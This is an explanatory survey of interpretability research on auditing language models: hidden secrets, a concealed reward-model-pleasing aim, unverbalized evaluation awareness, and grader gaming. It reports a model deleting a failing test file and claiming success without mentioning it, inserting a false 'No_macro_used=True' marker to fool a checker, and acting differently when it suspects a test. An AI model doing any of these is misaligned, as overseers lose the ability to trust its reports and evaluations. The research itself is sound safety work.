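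Attribution graphs can show where an answer came from as well as when it appeared. Besides the two cosine problems described earlier, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a similar problem it could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model computed the square root of 64 and used the result, as it had written in its reasoning. In the problem where it claimed to have used a calculator, its guess at the cosine might still have had some basis, because the model may know that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

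In the third graph, the model worked backwards from the user's suggested answer of 4. If the model derives its steps from the suggestion, changing the suggestion should change the steps. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion, the reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested answer. On the square-root problem, the model always computed 8 and reached the correct answer, with some second-guessing. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 also made the model less likely to write 0.8.

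This is the best evidence here for separating the cases, because the graphs match the results of changing the prompts. But the researchers used only three prompts and already had a clear idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the suggestion.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether NLA descriptions can reveal this kind of outside influence on a larger set of questions. Sood asked an open Qwen model and an open Gemma model opinion questions with no correct answer, taken from international surveys. Each model answered every question once as written and once with added pressure, such as a claim that most people chose option C. Sood counted an answer as swayed if it changed to the suggested option, which happened in 6% to 23% of trials.

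Sood then had the NLA describe the activation at the last token of the prompt that included the pressure, and trained a simple classifier on the words in the descriptions. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| What the classifier had to predict from the description | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.98 or higher |
| The option the pressure favoured, where measurable | 0.81 and 0.92 |
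| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The descriptions predicted whether the pressure had changed the model's answer about as well as the answer alone did. But the activations contained more information than the descriptions conveyed. When the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, a linear probe scored 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions, and even one dimension of the activation scored 0.77. When the pressure was a short biography of a user who preferred some option, the gap was smaller, with the probe scoring 0.68 and the descriptions 0.60.

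To find out why the descriptions lacked this information, Sood added a sentence to each one stating whether the influence had worked. Reconstruction was no better with true sentences than with false ones, and it was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. The training therefore does not seem to reward the verbalizer for reporting the influence. This test used a different set of questions, about opinions stated by users, and the descriptions predicted the influence better on that set (0.83 to 0.92). However, the set has only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

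The classifier considers only words and word pairs, so it could miss a connection expressed in a full sentence. Sood tried a language model as a judge, but it was unreliable. When Sood planted a unique word in the description of every swayed answer, the judge picked out the swayed answer only 43% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Gemma, compared with 50% by chance.

A description that mentions the pressure but not its effect is incomplete, but that doesn't make it false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a similar point about written reasoning. Many of the chains of thought that didn't mention an influential hint counted as faithful under other tests, more than half in some models. A hint's absence from a description is therefore not reliable evidence that it had no effect on the answer. The simplest check is to remove the hint and ask again.

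### A reader or a confidence probe

A confidence probe takes less compute than a reader and is easier to evaluate. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy. On the easier questions, they stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. No reader of the kind discussed here has comparable figures for detecting whether an answer is settled.

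However, such probes may detect how hard a question is rather than how confident the model is. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used probes to predict when a model would answer a question wrongly, and they scored 0.58 to 0.72. The failure rate of five other models on the same question scored 0.86 to 0.93, without using any activations from the model under test. The probes therefore mostly detected question difficulty. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be right also predicted errors better than the probes did, scoring 0.72 to 0.84.

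Comparing several answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that activations from early in the reasoning add little to a measure of difficulty across different questions, but can still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) adds a control in which the model often cannot work out the answer. The model judges a statement about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, a probe scored 0.58 and the model's verdict 0.54, both close to chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the verdict 0.59. The probe therefore found hidden information mainly where the model could have computed some. Activation readers need a similar test because the activation oracle in the missing-information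 test gave nearly the same verdict whether or not Qwen had the information it needed.

Even a perfect confidence probe could not separate reasoning from guessing. A model can have high confidence in a memorised answer and low confidence in one it has worked out, so the probe might give the same high score to "Athens" whether or not the model used Plato to reach it. A probe for Plato would help, but someone would first have to identify Plato as the middle step, and would have to do the same for every other question in a set of five thousand.

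A reader can suggest the middle step, and a user can test that suggestion by replacing the step. If the answer stays "Athens" after a replacement that worked on similar questions, the model was probably guessing, even if the reader clearly named Plato.

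## Recovering knowledge a model was trained to hide

A reading of "Plato" is hard to grade because nobody knows for certain what Llama computed before it answered "Athens". Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a fact and training a model to learn it, act on it and deny knowing it. They can then mark each reading right or wrong. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

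### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model organism that later studies have reused:

- The secret-word models play Taboo. Each gives hints about one word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the 300 training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
- The user-gender models learned from 500 questions on topics such as health, with answers that always suited a woman or, in another version, a man. They tailor their advice to that gender but deny knowing it.
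- The encoded-instruction model receives an ordinary question along with an instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, and refuses to reveal it.

To compare tools, Cywiński and colleagues gave each tool's output to a small language model, the auditor, and counted how often it guessed the secret. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

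The most effective methods did not look inside the model. In one, called prefilling, the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, the model continued the user's message. Both revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

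The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. The prompts in these tests asked for the secret directly, and a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, leaving little in its activations for a tool to find.

### Oracles against earlier tools

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on the same three kinds of model, with 20 different secret words. They saved the target's activations on one of these demands and asked the oracle one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit lens, the best earlier tool for reading activations on this task. It also beat the earlier activation tools on encoded instructions, by 59% to 52%, and on gender.

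The oracle matched or beat the best black-box prompting method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, on two of the three tasks. On the third, the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, far below prefilling. Prefilling the model's replies is therefore worth trying first where possible, since it uses fewer resources and doesn't require activations.

The 21% on the secret word is stronger evidence that the oracle recovers the target's hidden knowledge than the 59% on the encoded instruction. The secret word is in neither the prompt nor the training data, so an oracle that only recovered nearby text would get it wrong. The encoded instruction is in the prompt, and Llama could already decode some Base64 before the fine-tuning. Since the oracle is a copy of Llama, it may have recovered the code from the activations and decoded it itself.

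### How much confidence an answer deserves

An oracle that is right 21% of the time is useful only if its users can tell which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure confidence in an answer. They chose the secret-word task because it needs no judge and produces plenty of wrong answers to compare with the right ones, whereas the oracle is almost always right on the gender task.

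The experiment covered oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target model and three questions to the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

One of their measures is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

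Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. An oracle that gives every answer a confidence of 80% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2. If it gave every answer 60%, the error would be zero, but the confidence wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures how well the confidence separates them.

The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four oracles.

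| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Scoring five labels, "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Asking for a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

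Scoring candidates requires a list of possible answers. The user computes the probability $p(w)$ that the oracle would write each word $w$ on the list, and divides by the total for the list:

$$c(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(w')}$$

Suppose the oracle would write "secret" with a probability of 0.30, "moon" with 0.12, and the other 19 candidates with a combined 0.08. Its most likely free answer would be "secret", which is useless. Restricting it to the 20 candidates makes "moon" the most likely answer, with a confidence of 0.12/0.20, or 60%.

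In almost every wrong free-text answer, the oracle named none of the 20 words and wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. Scoring the candidates found the right word for a third to a half of these samples, so an oracle can extract information that its written answer leaves out. When Torrielli and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the scored answers, at least 90% were right for every oracle.

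The confidences always add up to 100%, so the method picks a word even if the true secret is missing from the list, and its confidence may be high. In these tests, the list always contained the secret.

Without a list, the most dependable measure of confidence is agreement between repeated answers, which Bauer and colleagues also recommend. The user samples 20 answers, with some randomness, and uses the share that give the most common answer as the confidence in that answer. This share counts every wording of an answer, such as "moon" and "The word is moon", while the probability of one written answer covers only that wording. When Qwen3.6-27B was hiding the word "blue", agreement was 75% for one correct answer and 10% for one incorrect answer. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20.

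Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a low temperature, an oracle repeats the same answer even when it is wrong. Torrielli and colleagues suggest adjusting the temperature until average agreement matches accuracy on known secrets, and five secret words were enough to do this. The best value ranged from 1.0 to 2.0. When no secrets are known, they recommend 1.0, because its worst calibration error was lower than that of any other free-text method. A temperature of 1.5 had an even lower worst error (0.131), but a user could not have known this in advance. With more labelled answers, a rescaled probability of the written answer does about as well as agreement and needs one generation instead of 20.

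Asking the oracle how confident it is is not a reliable way to tell whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, which gives the error of 0.783 in the table. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' habit of expressing high confidence whether or not they are right. The oracle does contain some information about its uncertainty. When they computed the probabilities of five confidence labels instead of letting the oracle write a number, "very high" was nearly always the most likely label, but the size of its lead over the others helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

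Even these results depend on knowledge an auditor may not have. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on the known secrets. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through. Accuracy also varied about tenfold between secret words. An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list or known examples, so they can only rank the answers by agreement or probability and check the top ones by hand. In the worst case, this ranking has an AUC of 0.666, which means it places a right answer above a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

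### An audit for a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA can reveal an aim that explains dozens of separate habits, rather than a single fact such as a secret word. They used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden aim was to please reward models, the same aim that Lindsey and colleagues studied. Its pretraining data included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

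*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the original experiment with this kind of model. Three of four human teams found the model's hidden aim, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. Later audits by AI agents also depended on access to the training data. But Anthropic points out that in practice incriminating documents may be extremely rare, or no specific documents may be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran some audits without access to the training data.

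The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the target, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish in its report that the target knew its own habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

Without training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

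An auditor would need several runs. If each run wins 13% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

At 3% per run, the chance of getting at least one correct report in ten runs would be about 26%. But most of the ten reports would still be wrong, and in a real audit nobody could check them against a known answer, so the auditor would need some other test to recognise a correct one.

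The NLA raised agents' win rates when they could search all the training data, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents. Those agents did better than agents with all the data, because they soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study. Agents with all the data tended to look in the later training stages, where they expected misalignment to come from.

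The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later depth in their general tests of Claude NLAs, so an auditor who did the same would have missed the aim.

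The NLA was also initialised from the model under audit, so its verbalizer began with the target's own knowledge of the Oxford study. Its descriptions sometimes named the study, although its training text never mentioned it. The verbalizer could have decoded only "chocolate" from an activation and added the rest from that knowledge. The NLAs for the later layer provide some evidence against this, because they mentioned the biases without connecting them to reward models, though they presumably started with the same knowledge.

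Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since the knowledge came from the target in both cases. The source matters more for the claim that the aim was active during a particular reply. Running the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help to separate the two sources. Bersia and Gaintseva found that starting from the audited model made oracles worse at recovering a secret word, so doing this is not always an advantage.

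The win rates also depend on the grading rules. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had checked against 22 reports they graded by hand. They had extended an earlier rubric because it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. This change seems reasonable, but it means the rates can't be compared with those from earlier audits. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously.

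### Reading the difference between two models

If fine-tuning introduced a secret, the secret must lie in what fine-tuning changed. An auditor who also has the original model can run both on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

If the two models' activations are $(5, 4, 3)$ and $(5, 1, 3)$, the difference is $(0, 3, 0)$, and the matching values cancel.

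Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged this difference over 10,000 ordinary texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They converted the averages to tokens with the logit lens and a form of untrained reading, and used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

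An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts and the first agent only five.

An oracle or an NLA can describe the difference in sentences. Because NLAs are trained only on single activations, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first checked that they can handle sums of activations. They used word analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". With activations taken at the word itself, descriptions from the NLAs for four models included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever included the subtracted one.

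They then applied the NLAs to 20 secret-word versions of each of the four original models, using neutral prompts that never referred to the secret. For most versions, at least one description contained the secret word. The best tokens to check were those before the user's message, such as the ones that mark the start of the system prompt. Activations there cannot depend on what the user writes, so an auditor doesn't need a clever prompt or a reply from the model. If the word was missing from the description at one of these tokens, it usually appeared at another.

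Comparing the versions showed that some apparent successes were false. Most secret words appeared far more often in descriptions of the version trained to hide them than in descriptions of the others, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared whichever word the model was hiding.

Further training on differences helped the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B much more than the one for Gemma-3-12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the NLAs for naming the secret words of six versions, then tested them on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the share naming each of the other secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. After the training, the Qwen descriptions also mentioned hints or concealment less often, so an auditor who did not already know that the model was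 hiding a word might find them harder to interpret.

Simpler tools still do better on broader changes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three models that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An agent's conclusions scored an average of 3.55 out of 5 when it used Minder and colleagues' method, 3.18 with an oracle, 2.67 with an NLA and 1.80 with chat alone. The NLA descriptions tended to open with the style of a text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing, so the agent mistook the style for the main finding.

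### Secrets acquired in ordinary training

Most of these secrets came from short, narrow fine-tuning, which makes them easier to read. When every training example shares a theme, the model can reduce its loss by always representing that theme, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the relevant part of a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

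The traces fade when the training is less narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade was above 2 out of 5. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing in unrelated text can also weaken the hidden knowledge itself, and one of their models learned the false facts less well, so not all of the drop in grades comes from poorer reading of the activations.

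Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an early draft, they trained the secret-word models without unrelated chat, and activation tools looked unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much chat as secret-keeping data, and the oracle's 21% comes from this harder version. Karvonen and colleagues likewise used ordinary chat for half of the training data of their own models that give bad advice. On these models, the oracle and the method of Minder and colleagues both averaged about 2 out of 5, a score given for identifying the subject of the advice but not that something was wrong with it.

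The secret also has to be present in the activations being read. The hidden aim showed up when the agent asked for a recipe, which made the aim relevant. Knowledge stored in a model's weights may not appear in its activations at all. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name. The models could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly, but oracles for the open models recovered only about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%. These models were not trained to conceal anything, so the low rates reflect only the difficulty of finding the facts.

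Auditors also knew roughly what to look for. They questioned the oracle on the assumption that there was a secret word, and the best confidence method needed a list containing it. The NLA needed no question, but the researchers knew which layer to read. With an ordinarily trained model, an auditor would not know whether there was a secret, what form it took, which prompt would activate it or which layer would show it.

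A reader trained on one model becomes less reliable on later versions the more they differ from the original. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs reconstructed the activations of most lightly fine-tuned models about as well as those of the originals, though the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B did noticeably worse. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had continued training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. An auditor could train a new NLA on such a model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for theirs, but this would cost much more than reusing an existing one.

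*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The way a behaviour was planted strongly affected how easy it was to find. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder. The hidden-aim model in the NLA experiment learned about its biases from synthetic documents, so aims learned in other ways may be harder to find. The most effective tools on the 56 *AuditBench* models used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited.

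Of these cases, censorship in Qwen models is the closest to a secret produced by ordinary training, and the oracles did about as well on it as an ordinary copy of the model that read the conversation. Rates such as 21% and 12–15% are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit of an ordinary model would succeed. If such an audit finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden knowledge.

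## Finding suspicions and intentions that a model does not state

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. When researchers train a model to hide the word "moon", they can check a reading of its activations against that word. They cannot check a reading of evaluation awareness this way, because they did not plant the suspicion and cannot observe it directly.

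Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute that show the weakness of this method. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently recognised more tests than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but wrote about fewer of them. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 detected 12.5%. Without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

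### Counting suspicions with an NLA

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its reasoning that this might be a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

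NLA descriptions contain many false claims, so one such phrase is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built a measure they could compare across many transcripts. In each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test, and they counted the transcript as showing test awareness if at least one did. The hardest part of the grading was separating descriptions that mention a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

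They applied the measure to nine tests of capability and seven of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. It reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic reports a figure under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

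Internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, served as another control. The measure flagged 2 of 50 (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so a description can mention evaluation because it is the topic, even if the model does not suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so a test that scores just over 5% is hard to distinguish from ordinary coding sessions.

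The verbalizer might also recognise a benchmark that the target model did not. The grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as aware (MMLU is a well-known multiple-choice exam for models). The verbalizer could have recovered part of a question from the activation and added the benchmark's name from its own training.

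### Three substitutes for an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check the measure against the model's actual suspicion, so they changed things that should raise or lower that suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell with them. The comparison between tests and real use was the first of three such manipulations.

In the second, they computed the difference between Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt stating that it is being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt, then steered the model with this difference. On all six tests they tried, adding the difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. The six included two capability tests on which the model never mentioned a test in writing.

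For the third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. One exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help with the results. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The three results support one another because they have different weaknesses. A verbalizer that merely recovered the text and recognised an exam question would also produce higher figures for tests and lower ones for realistic rewrites. That cannot explain the steering results, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. But adding a "testing" direction puts the idea of testing into the activations, so a description that mentions testing shows only that the NLA can detect what was added. Subtracting the direction is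 more informative, because the drop suggests that the original descriptions depended on something the model represented about testing. Together, the manipulations are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with that representation, but they do not show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

Like the pooled detection rate for two-hop questions, the score rises with the number of descriptions. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others, 50 tokens would give a score of about 4.9% and 300 tokens about 26%, with no change in the model. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test 20% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice of rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

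On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in writing. This is partly because a response runs to several thousand tokens and the suspicion takes up only a few of them, so a random sample of 50 can easily miss it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention a test, which sampling cannot explain. A low score on another test is therefore poor evidence that the model suspected nothing.

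### A model that marks its suspicions

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* instead trains a model to reveal its suspicion in code. The researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B used the sign, but it also reasoned at length about tests and whether to use it. Further training on edited transcripts removed most of this reasoning while preserving the use of the sign.

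When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, it wrote § on 99.7% of MMLU questions and in 14.8% of WildChat conversations, which come from real users. Adding a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison, so the model's use of § does not depend only on the question's format.

But the sign covers only one kind of suspicion. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen wrote that a question looked like a test question, and was slightly less common where Qwen wrote that the user intended to test it. The model wrote § on only 5.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests, but on 94.3% when the system prompt said it was in an evaluation. The organism is therefore a better stand-in for a model that recognises a test question than for one that suspects a trap, as Opus 4.6 may have done in the blackmail test.

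The researchers then tried to predict from the activations whether the sign would appear. They read only activations from before the sign, and they built all their tools on the original Qwen, so no tool could have learned what § meant. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each tool, at a token just before the model starts to reason.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
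|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the tools is reliable, and these figures overstate their performance because the researchers chose the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle after seeing the results. The BBH row provides little evidence, because the first word of those prompts ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

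The oracle's training also seems to have contributed little. When the researchers switched off the fine-tuned weights and asked the original Qwen the same question, the median AUC was 0.362. An AUC below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank examples in the wrong order. Reversing them would give 0.638, slightly better than the oracle, but a user would need labelled examples to know to do this. Without reversal, the best of the 18 versions that lacked the fine-tuned weights scored 0.580.

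Poor prediction at this token could mean that the model had not yet formed a suspicion. The probes should then do better later, during the reasoning, but there they scored close to chance on WildChat and Triggers. The study did not include an NLA, so nobody has yet checked the Opus 4.6 measure against labels of this kind.

### Suspicion in audits before release

Anthropic also uses NLAs when it audits a model before release, and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. In many of these audits, another model plays the user and invents difficult scenarios.

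For Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, Anthropic read the activations at the token just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write. After scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring were removed, 7.6% of turns showed awareness of an evaluation, which the model mostly did not put in writing, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real Claude Code sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. These figures count turns, so they are not comparable with the Opus 4.6 figures, which count whole transcripts.

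A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with these readings, so Anthropic has more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged. In one such case, a customer of a fictional credit union asked about beneficiaries in a way that hinted at suicide. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in distress, while the NLA descriptions mentioned an AI safety test and a rubric.

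The Mythos 5 system card (June 2026) compares three measures of the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. Anthropic took 300 tokens from each transcript and calculated the share of NLA descriptions that mentioned an evaluation, which avoids the problem with counting any single mention. It also ran probes on the same tokens, and asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a synthetic evaluation. All three measures separated audits from real sessions and rose with how suspicious another model judged the scenario to be.

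But across the audit transcripts, the three measures correlated only weakly. They disagreed most about audits built from real Claude Code sessions, which the probes scored about the same as actual sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question scored them much higher. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed. The follow-up question has a known bias, since a model that thinks carefully about whether it was in a test may reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time. It also depends on the model answering honestly.

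Anthropic tested whether the suspicion affects behaviour by subtracting directions related to evaluation awareness. On an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. On Mythos 5, where the subtraction was much weaker, only one of three directions had a clear effect, and some unrelated control directions increased misaligned behaviour by a similar amount. The direction with the clear effect came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed, so it may represent more than awareness of a test. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway.

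### Thinking about the grader

A model in training may also infer that its answer will be graded and try to please the grader instead of doing the task. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no effect, at the top of its script. NLA descriptions of those tokens included "compliance marker" and "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Others included speculation about what the grader would check, although the model wrote nothing about grading.

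The script alone is strong evidence of an attempt to fool a checker, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to put a false statement in an unused variable. A person reading the script would probably suspect this, and a verbalizer that had recovered only the variable's name would probably produce the same explanation. Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote.

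In a second transcript, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. About 10% of the NLA's descriptions across the transcript referred to a grader, and one described a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for graders. Anthropic trusts the NLA here because the references to a grader recurred so often, and it suspects that its sparse autoencoders were too small to learn a grader feature. This time the system prompt had mentioned a reward, so the idea of a grader was already in the text.

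Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same behaviour in a simpler setting, where Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number and usually gave an even one. A line of code in the system prompt gave a reward of 0.2 for an even answer and nothing for an odd one. Without that line, Opus always gave an odd number. Opus never mentioned the reward when the line was present, but the NLA descriptions indicated that it knew even numbers earned a reward, suspected an alignment test and was still considering both kinds of answer.

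The steering test that replaced "reward" with "penalty" acted on the token that closes the line of code, where the model strongly represented the reward. The researchers averaged the edits from five descriptions and repeated the test ten times with new descriptions. The rise in odd answers shows that this representation affects the answer. As Šekrst and Geld object, it does not show that the representation is a belief.

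Removing the line of code is a simpler way to show that the reward influenced the answer, and it needs no NLA. But the NLA makes it possible to change how the model represents the reward without changing the prompt. The behaviour is fragile, as it apparently fails to replicate through Anthropic's public interface and varies with the size of the reward and even with small numerical differences in how the model runs.

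The system card for Mythos 5 looks for the same behaviour on a larger scale, in coding tasks from the training of a different version of the model. Anthropic again read 50 tokens per transcript. It separated passive awareness, in which the model represents that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most cases were passive, and the exploitative cases occurred almost entirely in tasks that Anthropic had already classed as exploitable because of how they were graded. Both kinds became more common in those tasks as training progressed.

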